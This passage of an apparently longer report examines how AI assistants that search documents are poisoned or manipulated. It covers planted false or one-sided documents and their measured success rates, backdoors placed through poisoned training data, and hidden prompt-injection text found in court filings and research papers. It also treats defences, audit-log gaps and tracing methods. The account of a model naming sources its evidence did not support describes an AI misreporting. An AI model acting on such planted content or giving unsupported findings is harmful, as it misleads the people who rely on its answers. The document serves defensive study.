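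Unfamiliar hiding methods are harder to detect. Thienpreecha and Subramanian left some methods out of their detector's training to test whether it would still recognise them. When a message was spread across the initial letters of visible text, the detector rated the manipulated file as more suspicious than its harmless version only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Comparing the page with its extracted text doesn't reveal such a message, because every letter of it is visible on the page.

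Comparing an image of a document with its text also misses an instruction that is in plain view and reads like normal business. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, and an image of it would have matched its text. A detector strict enough to stop such an email would also stop many real requests from customers and suppliers, since the words may be the same and only the sender's purpose differs. A brochure that contains a false claim in ordinary type but no instruction will pass a search for hidden instructions, however well the detector works.

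## Whether false or one-sided documents can be recognised

Suppose a supplier's brochure says that a scanner needs servicing every two years, when it needs servicing every six months. The sentence is visible and contains no instruction. Someone has to know the scanner or have a reason to distrust the supplier to recognise that the sentence is false.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly as knowledge poisoning. In their experiments, the planted documents usually changed the answer, but many of the experiments made the attack easier than it would be against a company's files.

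### How a planted document reaches the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The retrieval condition requires the document to rank among the top *k* passages that the system retrieves for the target question, where *k* is a fixed number, often five. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer after reading the document.

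To rank passages, the system compares the list of numbers that represents each passage's meaning with the list for the question. It often does this by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Real lists may contain a thousand numbers. In an invented example with only two, an employee asks how often the scanner needs servicing, and the system represents the question as (0.8, 0.6).

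| Passage | Numbers | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's planted page on service intervals | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.96 |
| Hospital's general guide to its scanners | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.94 |
| Engineers' log, with two services a year | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.00 = 0.80 |
| Canteen menu | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.8 × (−0.60) + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.00 |

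If *k* is 2, the model reads the supplier's page and the general guide. Without the planted page, it would have read the log, which contains the right answer. The score measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether it is true, so a page written to answer one question can outscore a log that covers many other topics.

To succeed, a planted text must be retrieved and must lead the model to a chosen wrong answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues tested texts written to do only one of these, using a standard set of questions and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Texts that just repeated the question always reached the top five results, but the model gave the wrong answer only 3 per cent of the time. Texts that only argued for the wrong answer reached the top five about half the time and succeeded for 69 per cent of questions. Texts that repeated the question and also argued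 for the wrong answer succeeded for 97 per cent.

The full experiment covered three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, with 100 questions for each collection and five planted texts per question. Depending on the collection, Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 91 to 99 per cent of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did so for 92 to 97 per cent. Planted claims worked better than planted commands in all three collections.

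These results are less surprising than the size of the collections suggests. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so in the Wikipedia test an average of 4.8 of the five passages the model read were false. The millions of other passages offered little protection because they never reached the model. When the system retrieved more than five passages, the model also read some genuine ones, and the attack succeeded less often.

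### One document instead of five

Later attacks needed less material. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) described a stronger version, in which the document presents the false answer as a recent correction to an accepted fact and supports it with invented events and endorsements. The attack works because the model accepts the newer claim and nothing in the system checks whether the named institutions endorsed it.

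They tested four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama and Qwen families on 100 questions from each of the three collections that Zou, Geng and colleagues had used, but this time the collections were small samples.

| Source of the questions | Genuine passages | Planted documents | Success of ToxicRAG | Success of PoisonedRAG with one text per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
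| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% | 22–46% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% | 34–43% |

Each question had only one planted document, but the Natural Questions sample contained little more than one genuine passage per question, so nearly half of the sample was false and the planted document had hardly any competition for retrieval. In the MS-MARCO sample, which had about 91 genuine passages per question, planted documents reached the top five results for only 66 per cent of questions. When they did, the models seem to have given the false answer more than nine times in ten, so in that test getting a document retrieved was harder for the attacker than getting the model to give the false answer.

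The percentages are also unreliable. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time in the main test but 71 per cent in a second test with the same stated settings. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and may have used different questions in each. They also tried HotpotQA samples of up to 100,000 passages and report that success varied less with sample size than it did for an older attack. They did not test any defences. Their results show that one document can be enough, but are a poor guide to how often it would be enough in a company's files.

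Ready-made attacks can fail against search systems that first extract people, things and the relations between them, then link these in a network called a knowledge graph. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, found that the success of ordinary poisoning fell by up to 80 per cent in such systems. An isolated false claim ranks low because it has few links to the rest of the network, and a bare command may contain nothing to extract. The researchers then designed an attack that uses an invented history to connect the true fact to the false claim, and it worked considerably better than the older attacks.

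### True facts and a tilted answer

A planted document can meet both conditions without containing a false statement. Suppose a scanner takes very sharp images, uses little power and breaks down every month. A supplier could add several documents about its image quality and power consumption that never mention the breakdowns. An assistant that retrieved only these documents would recommend the scanner, and every sentence of its answer would be true.

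Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect, which they call stance poisoning, in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They used 210 questions on 42 contested public topics. For each topic, they added two to seven documents written by a language model, all arguing for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after reviewing doubtful cases, judged that all 252 made claims supported by their sources. Another model then scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal in question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

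With seven supportive documents per topic, Claude Opus 4.8 scored an average of +0.37, or about 78 more supportive answers than opposing ones out of 209. With seven opposing documents per topic, it averaged −0.33. In a separate test without planted documents, it averaged +0.04. Two documents per topic had a much weaker effect, with averages of +0.12 for supportive documents and −0.13 for opposing ones. Models from four other developers shifted in the same directions, although Google's Gemma 4 moved only slightly towards opposition.

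The seven planted documents made up an average of 19 per cent of the documents that argued about a topic, but all the planted documents made up less than 1 per cent of the collection. On average, fewer than two of the five passages the model read were planted. An attacker can therefore tilt an answer on a contested question without supplying all five passages.

A fact-checker that compares each claim with a reliable source will pass a one-sided document whose claims are all true. A consistency check looks for documents that contradict each other, but a report of sharp images doesn't contradict a report of frequent breakdowns. Some defences look for documents that differ in meaning from the rest, but a one-sided document is on the same topic as the others and may read like them. An answer based on one-sided documents can also pass a test of whether it reflects its sources. The problem is the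 information missing from the documents the model was given, which nobody can find by examining them one at a time.

Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the retrieved passages as a group. A small classifier sorts the 20 best-matching passages into supportive, opposing and neutral. The system gives the model the two best-ranked supportive passages, the two best-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a category has too few, the system searches down to the 50th passage, then fills any remaining gap with the highest-ranked passages, whatever their category. It also warns the model that its material may be one-sided. The table shows the average scores with seven planted documents per topic.

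| What the model received | Supportive documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| Top five passages | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five passages and the warning | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Five balanced passages | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Five balanced passages and the warning | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The warning alone had little effect because it could not supply the missing evidence. Balancing produced most of the effect, even though the model still read about one planted document per question. Sorting 20 passages took 89 milliseconds with a graphics processor, or about 1.5 per cent of the time Claude took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took nearly a second, or 16 per cent. When the collection contained no planted documents, the answers did not get worse and covered more arguments.

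The classifier correctly sorted 90 per cent of the planted documents, and when it was wrong, it mostly confused support with opposition. At the highest level of poisoning, it had missorted at least one of the final five passages for between 23 and 30 per cent of questions. Yang and colleagues tested only English documents and one search system.

A more basic problem is that the rule balances the two sides even when the evidence favours one. Suppose 45 of the 50 best-matching reports call a scanner unreliable and five praise it. The model would still be given two of each, and a supplier who planted the praise would benefit from the defence. The method suits political questions without an agreed answer better than questions about how often a machine breaks down. It would also need changes to compare three suppliers, where the evidence doesn't divide into two sides.

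It is debatable whether such cases are security incidents. One honest brochure is ordinary marketing, even if it leaves out the product's faults. There is a stronger case for calling it an attack when someone floods a collection with documents and hides that they come from the same source.

### Poisoned training documents

An outsider can also plant documents on the public web in the hope that a developer will train a model on them. Manipulating a model this way may take fewer documents than experts had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 planted documents, but not 100, were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish whenever a particular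 trigger phrase appeared.

The same 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. The experiment did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test with a different behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

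Later results on survival are mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on real web pages and followed them through the usual filters. They estimated that an attempt on a randomly chosen page had a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through.

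They also trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival. Their largest raw model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the brand in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After both were trained as assistants, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent, so most of the effect had gone. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a hidden behaviour could survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters when 0.1 per cent of the original training data was poisoned. The attack was more successful in larger models.

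A developer can't rule out such effects by asking the model about the relevant facts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. Asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In a game that used their answers to choose a city, they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Conversely, some models favoured the right capital when asked directly, but the false training still changed their choices in the game.

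Organisations that buy an assistant depend on the developer to prevent training-data poisoning. They have much more control over the documents their assistant searches.

### Who can write to a company's files

Most experiments on knowledge poisoning assume that the attacker can add documents. Zou, Geng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, set up false websites or use an insider, while Lu and colleagues do not address how the documents would be added. How realistic the assumption is depends on which sources the assistant searches.

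| Source | Who can add text | Whose answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Anyone with a website | Anyone whose question brings up the page |
| An employee's mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | That employee |
| Shared mailbox or supplier portal | Any customer or bidder | Staff with access |
| Internal wiki | Employees and contractors | Staff with access |
| Approved policies | A few editors | Staff with access |

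An outsider can use the web, the mailboxes and the portal without breaking into anything. Adding a page to the wiki would take a willing insider or a stolen account, and misuse of a stolen account might set off a credential alert. Text an employee invents is not untrusted content as defined here. But an employee might copy a supplier's claim into the wiki in good faith, where it would look like the company's own information.

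The attacker also has to anticipate the question. In both PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG, the attacker knew it in advance. A supplier can guess that a buyer will ask for a comparison, but not how the buyer will word it. This may be less of an obstacle because some attacks target a whole topic. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 studied attacks that do not depend on knowing a question or record beforehand.

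A company's files can be harder to poison than a test collection because they often contain several genuine documents on the same subject, such as a contract, a service log and emails. They can also be easier to poison because the facts in them are private. Chen, Li and colleagues note that a model can sometimes correct a claim that clearly conflicts with what it learned in training. A model has probably learned who runs a famous company, but not how often a particular hospital's scanner needs servicing.

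The easiest attack is probably for a supplier to make a false claim about its own product. The assistant is supposed to read the supplier's documents, the questions are predictable, and the buyer may have no other source. An outsider would find it much harder to change an answer about the hospital's own leave policy, as long as the assistant searched only the approved policies.

### Defences for a document collection

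Xu and colleagues found that 42 of the 64 papers on attacks begin with material planted before the search, but only four of the 56 papers on defences begin by protecting the document collection. Most defences try to filter out or outweigh bad passages later.

Restricting write permissions is the most direct protection for internal files. An organisation can let only named editors change its policies and can keep outsiders' documents in a separate collection. But a supplier portal has to accept documents from suppliers. Reviewing 1,000 of them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and the reviewer might still not know the true service interval.

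Source weighting gives some sources more influence than others. On breakdowns, the engineers' log would count for more than a brochure, because the supplier can't write to the log and the engineers have less reason to flatter the product. This method needs reliable provenance, meaning a record of who wrote each document and how it arrived. The same record helps investigators trace an answer back to the document behind it. However, a new source starts with little influence even if it is honest, and a trusted source can still be wrong.

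Corroboration means accepting a claim only when independent sources agree. Suppose each of three sources has a 5 per cent chance of containing a planted claim, and the system accepts the claim if at least two of them state it. If the sources are independent, the chance of accepting the planted claim is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. If all three copied the same press release, the chance is still 5 per cent. A system that counts documents instead of independent sources may do even worse, since an attacker can plant as many documents as the upload rules allow.

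RobustRAG, one of the defences in the survey, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This stops one passage from influencing how the model reads the others. For a limited number of planted passages, it can guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of questions in a multiple-choice test, but to only 31 to 38 per cent when the same kind of question has no listed options. The guarantee holds only if genuine evidence outweighs false evidence, which it did not in PoisonedRAG's main experiment. Yang and colleagues add that the number of model calls grows with the number of passages, so five passages take at least five calls instead of one.

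Filters for retrieved passages often look for unnatural wording, weak links to other documents or suspicious similarity. Zou, Geng and colleagues found that filtering for unnatural wording was not enough to stop their attack, and Xu and colleagues warn that newer planted texts are fluent and fit the collection. A filter that compares the content of documents has a better chance of catching them. RAGShield checks numerical claims across sources and over time. Such a check could flag the brochure's two-year service interval if it also had the engineers' log, but not if the brochure was the only source. Few of these defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, though Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions.

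Stricter checks also delay true information. ToxicRAG's documents resemble a genuine update, and companies often change prices, rules and specifications. If an assistant ignored every new claim until a second source confirmed it, it would keep quoting last month's price after the supplier announced a new one. For such claims, the assistant can instead give the new figure and say that it comes only from the supplier. The buyer then knows to ask the engineers before relying on it.

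## Whether logs reveal an incident and allow it to be reconstructed

If nobody recognises a planted text before the model reads it, the organisation has to work out afterwards what happened, largely from its audit log, which records who or what accessed which data and when. Such logs are more useful for explaining an answer that somebody already suspects than for spotting a suspicious answer in the first place, and they often lack records that investigators need for the explanation.

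### What the log holds

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and sorted what an agent's logs can contain into five kinds of information: the inputs and results of each step, the agent's changing state, times and costs, any reasoning the agent writes down, and the agent's permissions. They warn that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence.

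Logs can show that an agent acted without showing exactly what it did, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Agents*. For example, a log may record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back. One missing field can also make a whole class of questions unanswerable. If a rule requires a person to approve an email before it goes out and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule, even with thousands of other entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran existing records of agents' work through a rule-checking program. The records rarely included approvals and never included times.

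According to Microsoft's audit documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot creates a record for each exchange if the organisation has auditing turned on. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* sets out the record's format.

| Item | In Copilot's audit record | Where else an investigator could look |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Yes | Sign-in records |
| Files, emails and sites read | Names or identifiers, and any sensitivity label | The files themselves, if they still exist unchanged |
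| Employee's prompt | An identifier, not the text | The employee's mailbox |
| Retrieved passages | No field | The source files, though these don't show which parts the model received |
| Answer | An identifier, not the text | The employee's mailbox |
| Tool calls | Plugins, and whether Copilot read, created or changed a file | Records of the mail system or other tools |
| Outbound requests | A marker for a Bing web search, but no list of addresses contacted | The company's network records, if the request crossed its network |
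| Model | Fields for its name and version | – |

Investigators can therefore tell from the record that Copilot read a supplier's proposal, but not which sentences reached the model. Microsoft says on another page that the audit log captures prompts and responses, which is misleading because the published format has only identifiers for them. The text of the prompts and responses is stored in the employee's mailbox, where investigators can retrieve it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting legal evidence. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft promises only that a separate monitoring tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat text.

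Two log fields point directly to manipulation. One flags each source in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection, and the other flags each prompt in which it detected a jailbreak, an attempt to get round the model's rules. Both work only if the software detects the attack. An email like EchoLeak's, which Microsoft's classifier let through, would not be flagged, and the record would look like that of any other question.

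Office 365 for IT Pros reports in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that audit logs omitted some of Copilot's file accesses until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025. The lack of an entry in logs from before the fix is therefore weak evidence that Copilot did not read a file.

Even a complete record is hard to search by document. If a hospital finds hidden text in a proposal, it will want to know which users received answers that drew on it. According to Microsoft, investigators who want to filter by the resources Copilot accessed have to export the records and filter them offline. Their time is limited, because audit data is kept for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with the more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026).

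### Searching for planted memory links

A deliberate search works best when an attack leaves a recognisable trace. The links that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source left one, because the web address contained the instruction. Microsoft published three queries that look for links to well-known AI assistants that include a prompt with words such as "remember" or "authoritative". One query searches email, another searches Teams messages, and the third searches records of links that employees clicked.

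An email match can show that the link arrived, and a recorded click that somebody opened it, but an investigator has to check that employee's saved memories to learn whether the assistant stored the claim. Microsoft advises users to delete suspicious entries, but an investigator would want to copy them first because they may be the best evidence of what influenced later answers.

The search relies on English keywords, so it can also miss prompts that are in another language or worded differently. Some of the keywords, such as "future" and "cite", also occur in harmless requests. The queries cover one week by default and 30 days at most, half the period that Microsoft's own study covered. Memory poisoning through a document or email that the assistant reads may involve no link for the search to find.

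In Microsoft's hypothetical case, the finance chief clicked a button on a blog, so the email and Teams queries would probably find nothing. Microsoft suggests searching browser history or a company's web gateway logs in the same way, which might reveal the click if someone had a reason to look.

### Tracing an answer to the text that caused it

Once somebody suspects an answer, investigators can try to find which of the passages given to the model caused it. An obvious method is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This fails when several planted passages support the same answer.

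In an invented example, a model gives a false answer with probability 0.95 when it reads two planted passages, 0.94 when it reads only one of them and 0.05 when it reads neither. Removing either passage alone lowers the probability by only 0.01, so each looks harmless. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this error by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. Each planted passage raises the probability by 0.89 if it is added first and by 0.01 if it is added second, an average of 0.45. With 200 passages, there are far too many possible orders to test them all.

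*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by testing passages in groups. It scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the answer, keeps the five best groups, splits each in half and repeats until five passages remain. It also averages only the largest fifth of a passage's effects, so that small effects like the 0.01 above don't dilute the score. The method still must run the model many times, and took between 96 and 645 seconds per answer on powerful graphics processors.

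Asking the model to cite its own sources takes much less computation, but an attacker can influence the reply. In one test, GPT-4o correctly cited 88 per cent of the planted passages, but 50 per cent when the attacker added instructions meant to mislead it.

AttnTrace, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), uses attention weights, which determine how strongly each token in a model's output draws on each earlier token. A planted passage usually has a few tokens with high weights, so the method averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Several planted passages can split the model's attention between them, so the method repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages, in which the planted ones are less likely to appear together.

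Outsiders can't read the attention weights of a commercial model, but they can use an open model as a stand-in. In one test of AttnTrace, Wang, Geng and colleagues used a small Llama model to trace attacks on GPT-5. Removing the five passages it identified cut the attacks' success rate from 60 per cent to zero. They also had GPT-4o-mini review a real paper of 18,350 words that contained a hidden instruction. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction highest.

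PromptLocate, the method by Jia and colleagues, looks for the injected text rather than the cause of a particular answer. It splits a document into segments wherever the meaning changes abruptly, then runs a specially trained detector on growing groups of segments until it finds an instruction. Finally, it searches the text after each instruction for material that fits poorly with the rest of the document. This step can find data that accompanies an instruction, but the method is not designed to find a false claim planted without one.

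The fourth method is TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. It finds the words in each retrieved document that most influence the model, and raises an alarm if the same ones recur in several documents. Those words often reveal the attacker's chosen answer.

| Method | What it starts from | Reported accuracy | Time per case |
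|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | A suspect answer and the passages behind it | Found 77–89% of planted passages | 96–645 seconds |
| AttnTrace | The same | Found 78–96% of planted passages | 6–44 seconds |
| PromptLocate | A document already flagged as contaminated | Found 95–100% of injected text on its main benchmark, 73–96% on agent tasks | About 11 seconds |
| TRACE | Retrieved documents, with no suspect answer | Flagged 88% of poisoned sets and 13% of clean ones | 1–9 seconds |

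The lower figures for TracLLM and AttnTrace come mainly from tests with planted instructions, and they understate how well the methods did. Each method identified five passages, but there were often more than five to find because an instruction could span two. In those tests, 96 to 99 per cent of the passages AttnTrace identified were malicious.

PromptLocate may work less well on long documents. When Wang, Geng and colleagues tested it on contexts of about 11,000 words, more than 90 per cent of the text it picked out was harmless. They were comparing it with their own method, but PromptLocate's developers, Jia and colleagues, may have tested it mostly on short texts, since they reported running times for samples of only 76 and 356 words.

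TracLLM, AttnTrace and PromptLocate cannot discover an incident that nobody suspects. TracLLM and AttnTrace need an answer that a user has reported or another tool has flagged, and PromptLocate needs a suspect document. Running AttnTrace on every answer would not solve this, because it returns the five most influential passages even when none of them is malicious.

TRACE does not need a suspect answer to start from, but its false alarms limit its use. At a false alarm rate of 13 per cent, 100,000 ordinary questions would produce about 13,000 alarms. The rate rose to 39 per cent in a small test where several legitimate documents supported the right answer, because such documents also repeat the same words. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and on attacks that planted five documents per question. A single planted brochure would be unlikely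 to trigger it.

### When an AI system reads the log

Investigators may also ask an AI system to reconstruct events from a long log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the AI system's findings would rest on evidence. The test used 64 actions by AI agents in a simulated bank, such as sending money to an account. The agents had labelled the documents they relied on, for example as "in-3", and a separate table showed which document each label meant.

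The researchers gave the log to two models and asked which earlier records contained a given value, such as the account number, and which of these the agent had cited. In tests where they withheld the table, the evidence supported no answer in 28 of the 64 cases, and the right response was to say so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of the 28 and was correct in 22 of those, apparently because it guessed well from the context. GPT-5.6 Luna gave unsupported answers in 21 cases and was correct in 12 of them.

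An investigator who has only the incomplete log can't tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones. Asking another model doesn't solve this problem, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. This matters in a dispute with a supplier, where the hospital has to be right and also show how it knows.

Given the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes in the 64 cases, with or without the table, and returned no answer when the evidence was missing. For questions like these, an investigator can let a model suggest a finding and use such a program to check it.

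The study used one simulated environment and no human investigators. The researchers removed the table on purpose, so their results do not measure how often real logs lack such a link. The source an agent cites also may not be what caused its action.

### The hospital six months later

Suppose the scanners from the purchasing example keep breaking down, and six months after the purchase a losing bidder asks why the winner ranked first. The letter with the leaked price is probably still in the hospital's mail archive. The hospital would need the following records to explain the ranking.

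| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| The officer's request, the assistant's standing instructions and its saved memories | What the officer asked for, and whether anything else favoured the firm |
| All three proposals exactly as uploaded | Whether the hidden text was in the file at the time |
| The passages the model received, in order | Whether the hidden text reached the model, and what was missing about the rivals |
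| The model's name, version and settings | How to repeat the comparison |
| The full answer | The ranking and the reasons given for it |
| Tool calls, letters and approvals | How the price got into the letter, and whether the officer checked it |
| Notes of the purchasing decision | Whether the people who decided relied on the ranking |

If the assistant was Copilot, the hospital would have only some of these. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so the audit record, which is kept for 180 days, would have expired one to four days earlier. The request and the answer might still be in the officer's mailbox, depending on how long the hospital keeps such messages. The audit record would not have preserved the passages, because its format does not include them.

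Even with every record, the hospital might only be able to estimate the probability that the hidden text decided the ranking. A model's output varies between runs, so investigators would have to repeat the comparison many times with and without the text. Suppose the firm comes first in 90 of 100 runs with the text and in 40 of 100 without it. If the text never cost the firm first place, it made the difference in 50 of the 90 wins, which puts the chance that it decided the original ranking at about 56 per cent. The hospital would have strong evidence that the firm tried to manipulate the ranking, but much weaker evidence that the firm would otherwise have lost.

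If the supplier has since replaced its proposal with a clean version, investigators who open the file will find no hidden text and may wrongly clear the firm. Microsoft offers a retention label that keeps the version of a file that Copilot referred to, but an administrator must set it up beforehand. Storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered, takes less space. Investigators could use the hash to tell that the current file differs from the one the assistant read, but they could not recover the hidden text from it.

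If the model has been replaced, the newer one may ignore the hidden instruction and rank the firm the same way with and without it, even if the instruction changed the old model's ranking. Investigators who have the original passages and answer could still use AttnTrace with a stand-in model. This might show that the hidden passage influenced the answer most, but not how the original model would have ranked the firm without it.

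If the logs have expired, the hospital may be unable to determine which files the assistant read, which version of the model it used or which other employees received answers based on the same proposal. It could run a new comparison from the surviving files, but would have to guess at the original conditions.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Nian and colleagues found such tamper-evident records, or something equivalent, in only two of the approaches they surveyed. In their own test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is too short to justify leaving out this protection.

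### The risk of keeping more

Fuller logs would have resolved most of the bidder's questions, but they would also have created another copy of its confidential prices. Soto explains in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft deliberately keeps prompts and answers out of the general audit log. Employees may type personal or confidential information into a prompt, and many administrators can read the log. If the log included prompts and answers, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could collect secrets from the whole organisation without manipulating the assistant.

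Storing the retrieved passages would increase this risk, because a single question can retrieve extracts from several confidential files. The copies might remain after the originals are deleted, or be accessible to people who aren't allowed to read those files. They would also include any planted instructions, which could influence an AI system that later reads the log.

Keeping records also creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents in a lawsuit could demand files because Copilot had consulted them, even briefly. The organisation could then have to review many documents that had little to do with the dispute.

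These risks are a better reason to restrict access to the text than to discard it. Microsoft requires a special role to view prompts and answers in its monitoring tool. An organisation could similarly let its security staff see names, times and hashes but require a second person's approval to open the passages. This would limit what an attacker could read with one stolen account, but it would also slow urgent investigations.

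The hospital could also keep full records only for decisions that someone is likely to challenge, such as tenders and job applications, and delete them once the challenge period has passed. It would keep less for everyday questions, so it would be unable to reconstruct an everyday answer that later turned out to matter, such as a wrong service interval given to an engineer.

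## How known cases were discovered, and who was told

Even the most complete log is of little use until somebody suspects that something went wrong. In nearly all the publicly known cases, somebody found the planted text by chance or by looking for it, rather than being alerted by an odd answer from an AI system.

### White space in a court filing

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer filed a motion in the Superior Court of Connecticut. The motion contained instructions in tiny white type for any AI system that read it to agree with the plaintiff and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of these instructions. The lawyer Brendan Palfreyman drew public attention to the case and wrote about it in *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (Harris Beach Murtha,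 2026).

A person rather than a program noticed the hidden text, but accounts differ on who it was. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court. Palfreyman credits the judge, Walter Spader, who was going through the case file on paper, and so do Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. The court order that 404 Media quotes mentions extra "white space" in two filings but not who saw it. The later decision, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, says only that "the Court identified text". Judges often call themselves "the Court", so it was probably Spader.

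On 31 July the court ordered the plaintiff to explain the hidden text and warned against hiding any more. The plaintiff then submitted three more filings that contained hidden jokes and a link to a video. At a hearing on 4 August, the plaintiff described the original instructions as an audit of whether the court used AI. Spader did not believe this. Two days later he withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required all further documents to be filed on paper.

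The hidden text had no effect on the case. The court does not use AI to review filings, and *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) reports that the judge had decided the motion from a printed copy. This was therefore an attempt rather than a quiet incident. Spader held that the attempt was wrong whether or not it worked, because the other side could neither see nor answer the message.

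A person discovered the hidden instruction after seeing a gap on the page. Someone who had read only an AI summary of the motion would not have seen the gap. The plaintiff told 404 Media that there were only two possible outcomes: either no AI system would read the instruction and nobody would ever discover it, or a system would read it and the audit would have worked. When 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, it ruled against the plaintiff. It did not mention the hidden instruction until the reporters asked about one, and then said it had noticed and ignored it.

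In two Brazilian cases, hidden instructions were caught by Galileu, an AI system that labour courts use. In May 2026 a court in Pará fined two lawyers 10 per cent of the amount claimed after Galileu found hidden instructions in a petition. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a similar discovery by Galileu in Bahia, published in July. These cases show that such a system can catch hidden instructions, but they don't show how many it misses.

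### Instructions in research papers

Reporters, rather than reviewers or editors, exposed the hidden instructions in scientific papers. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) dates the first report, by the newspaper Nikkei Asia, to 1 July 2025. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* says the reporters found 17 such papers on arXiv, a public server for research that journals have not yet reviewed, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. One paper had been online since December 2024, so its hidden text went unreported for at least six months, although anyone could have found it by selecting the words on the page. Ten days after Nikkei Asia's report, the journal Nature reported that it had independently found 18 such papers.

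The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18, by searching arXiv on 7 July 2025 for phrases typical of such instructions. Lin sorted them into four types:

- Ten demanded a positive review.
- Three told the AI system to recommend acceptance.
- Two made both demands.
- Three set out a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

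Seven of the first ten used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from one another. Smithsonian magazine traces a possible origin to a November 2024 social media post in which a researcher at the chip maker Nvidia suggested hiding guidance for AI reviewers.

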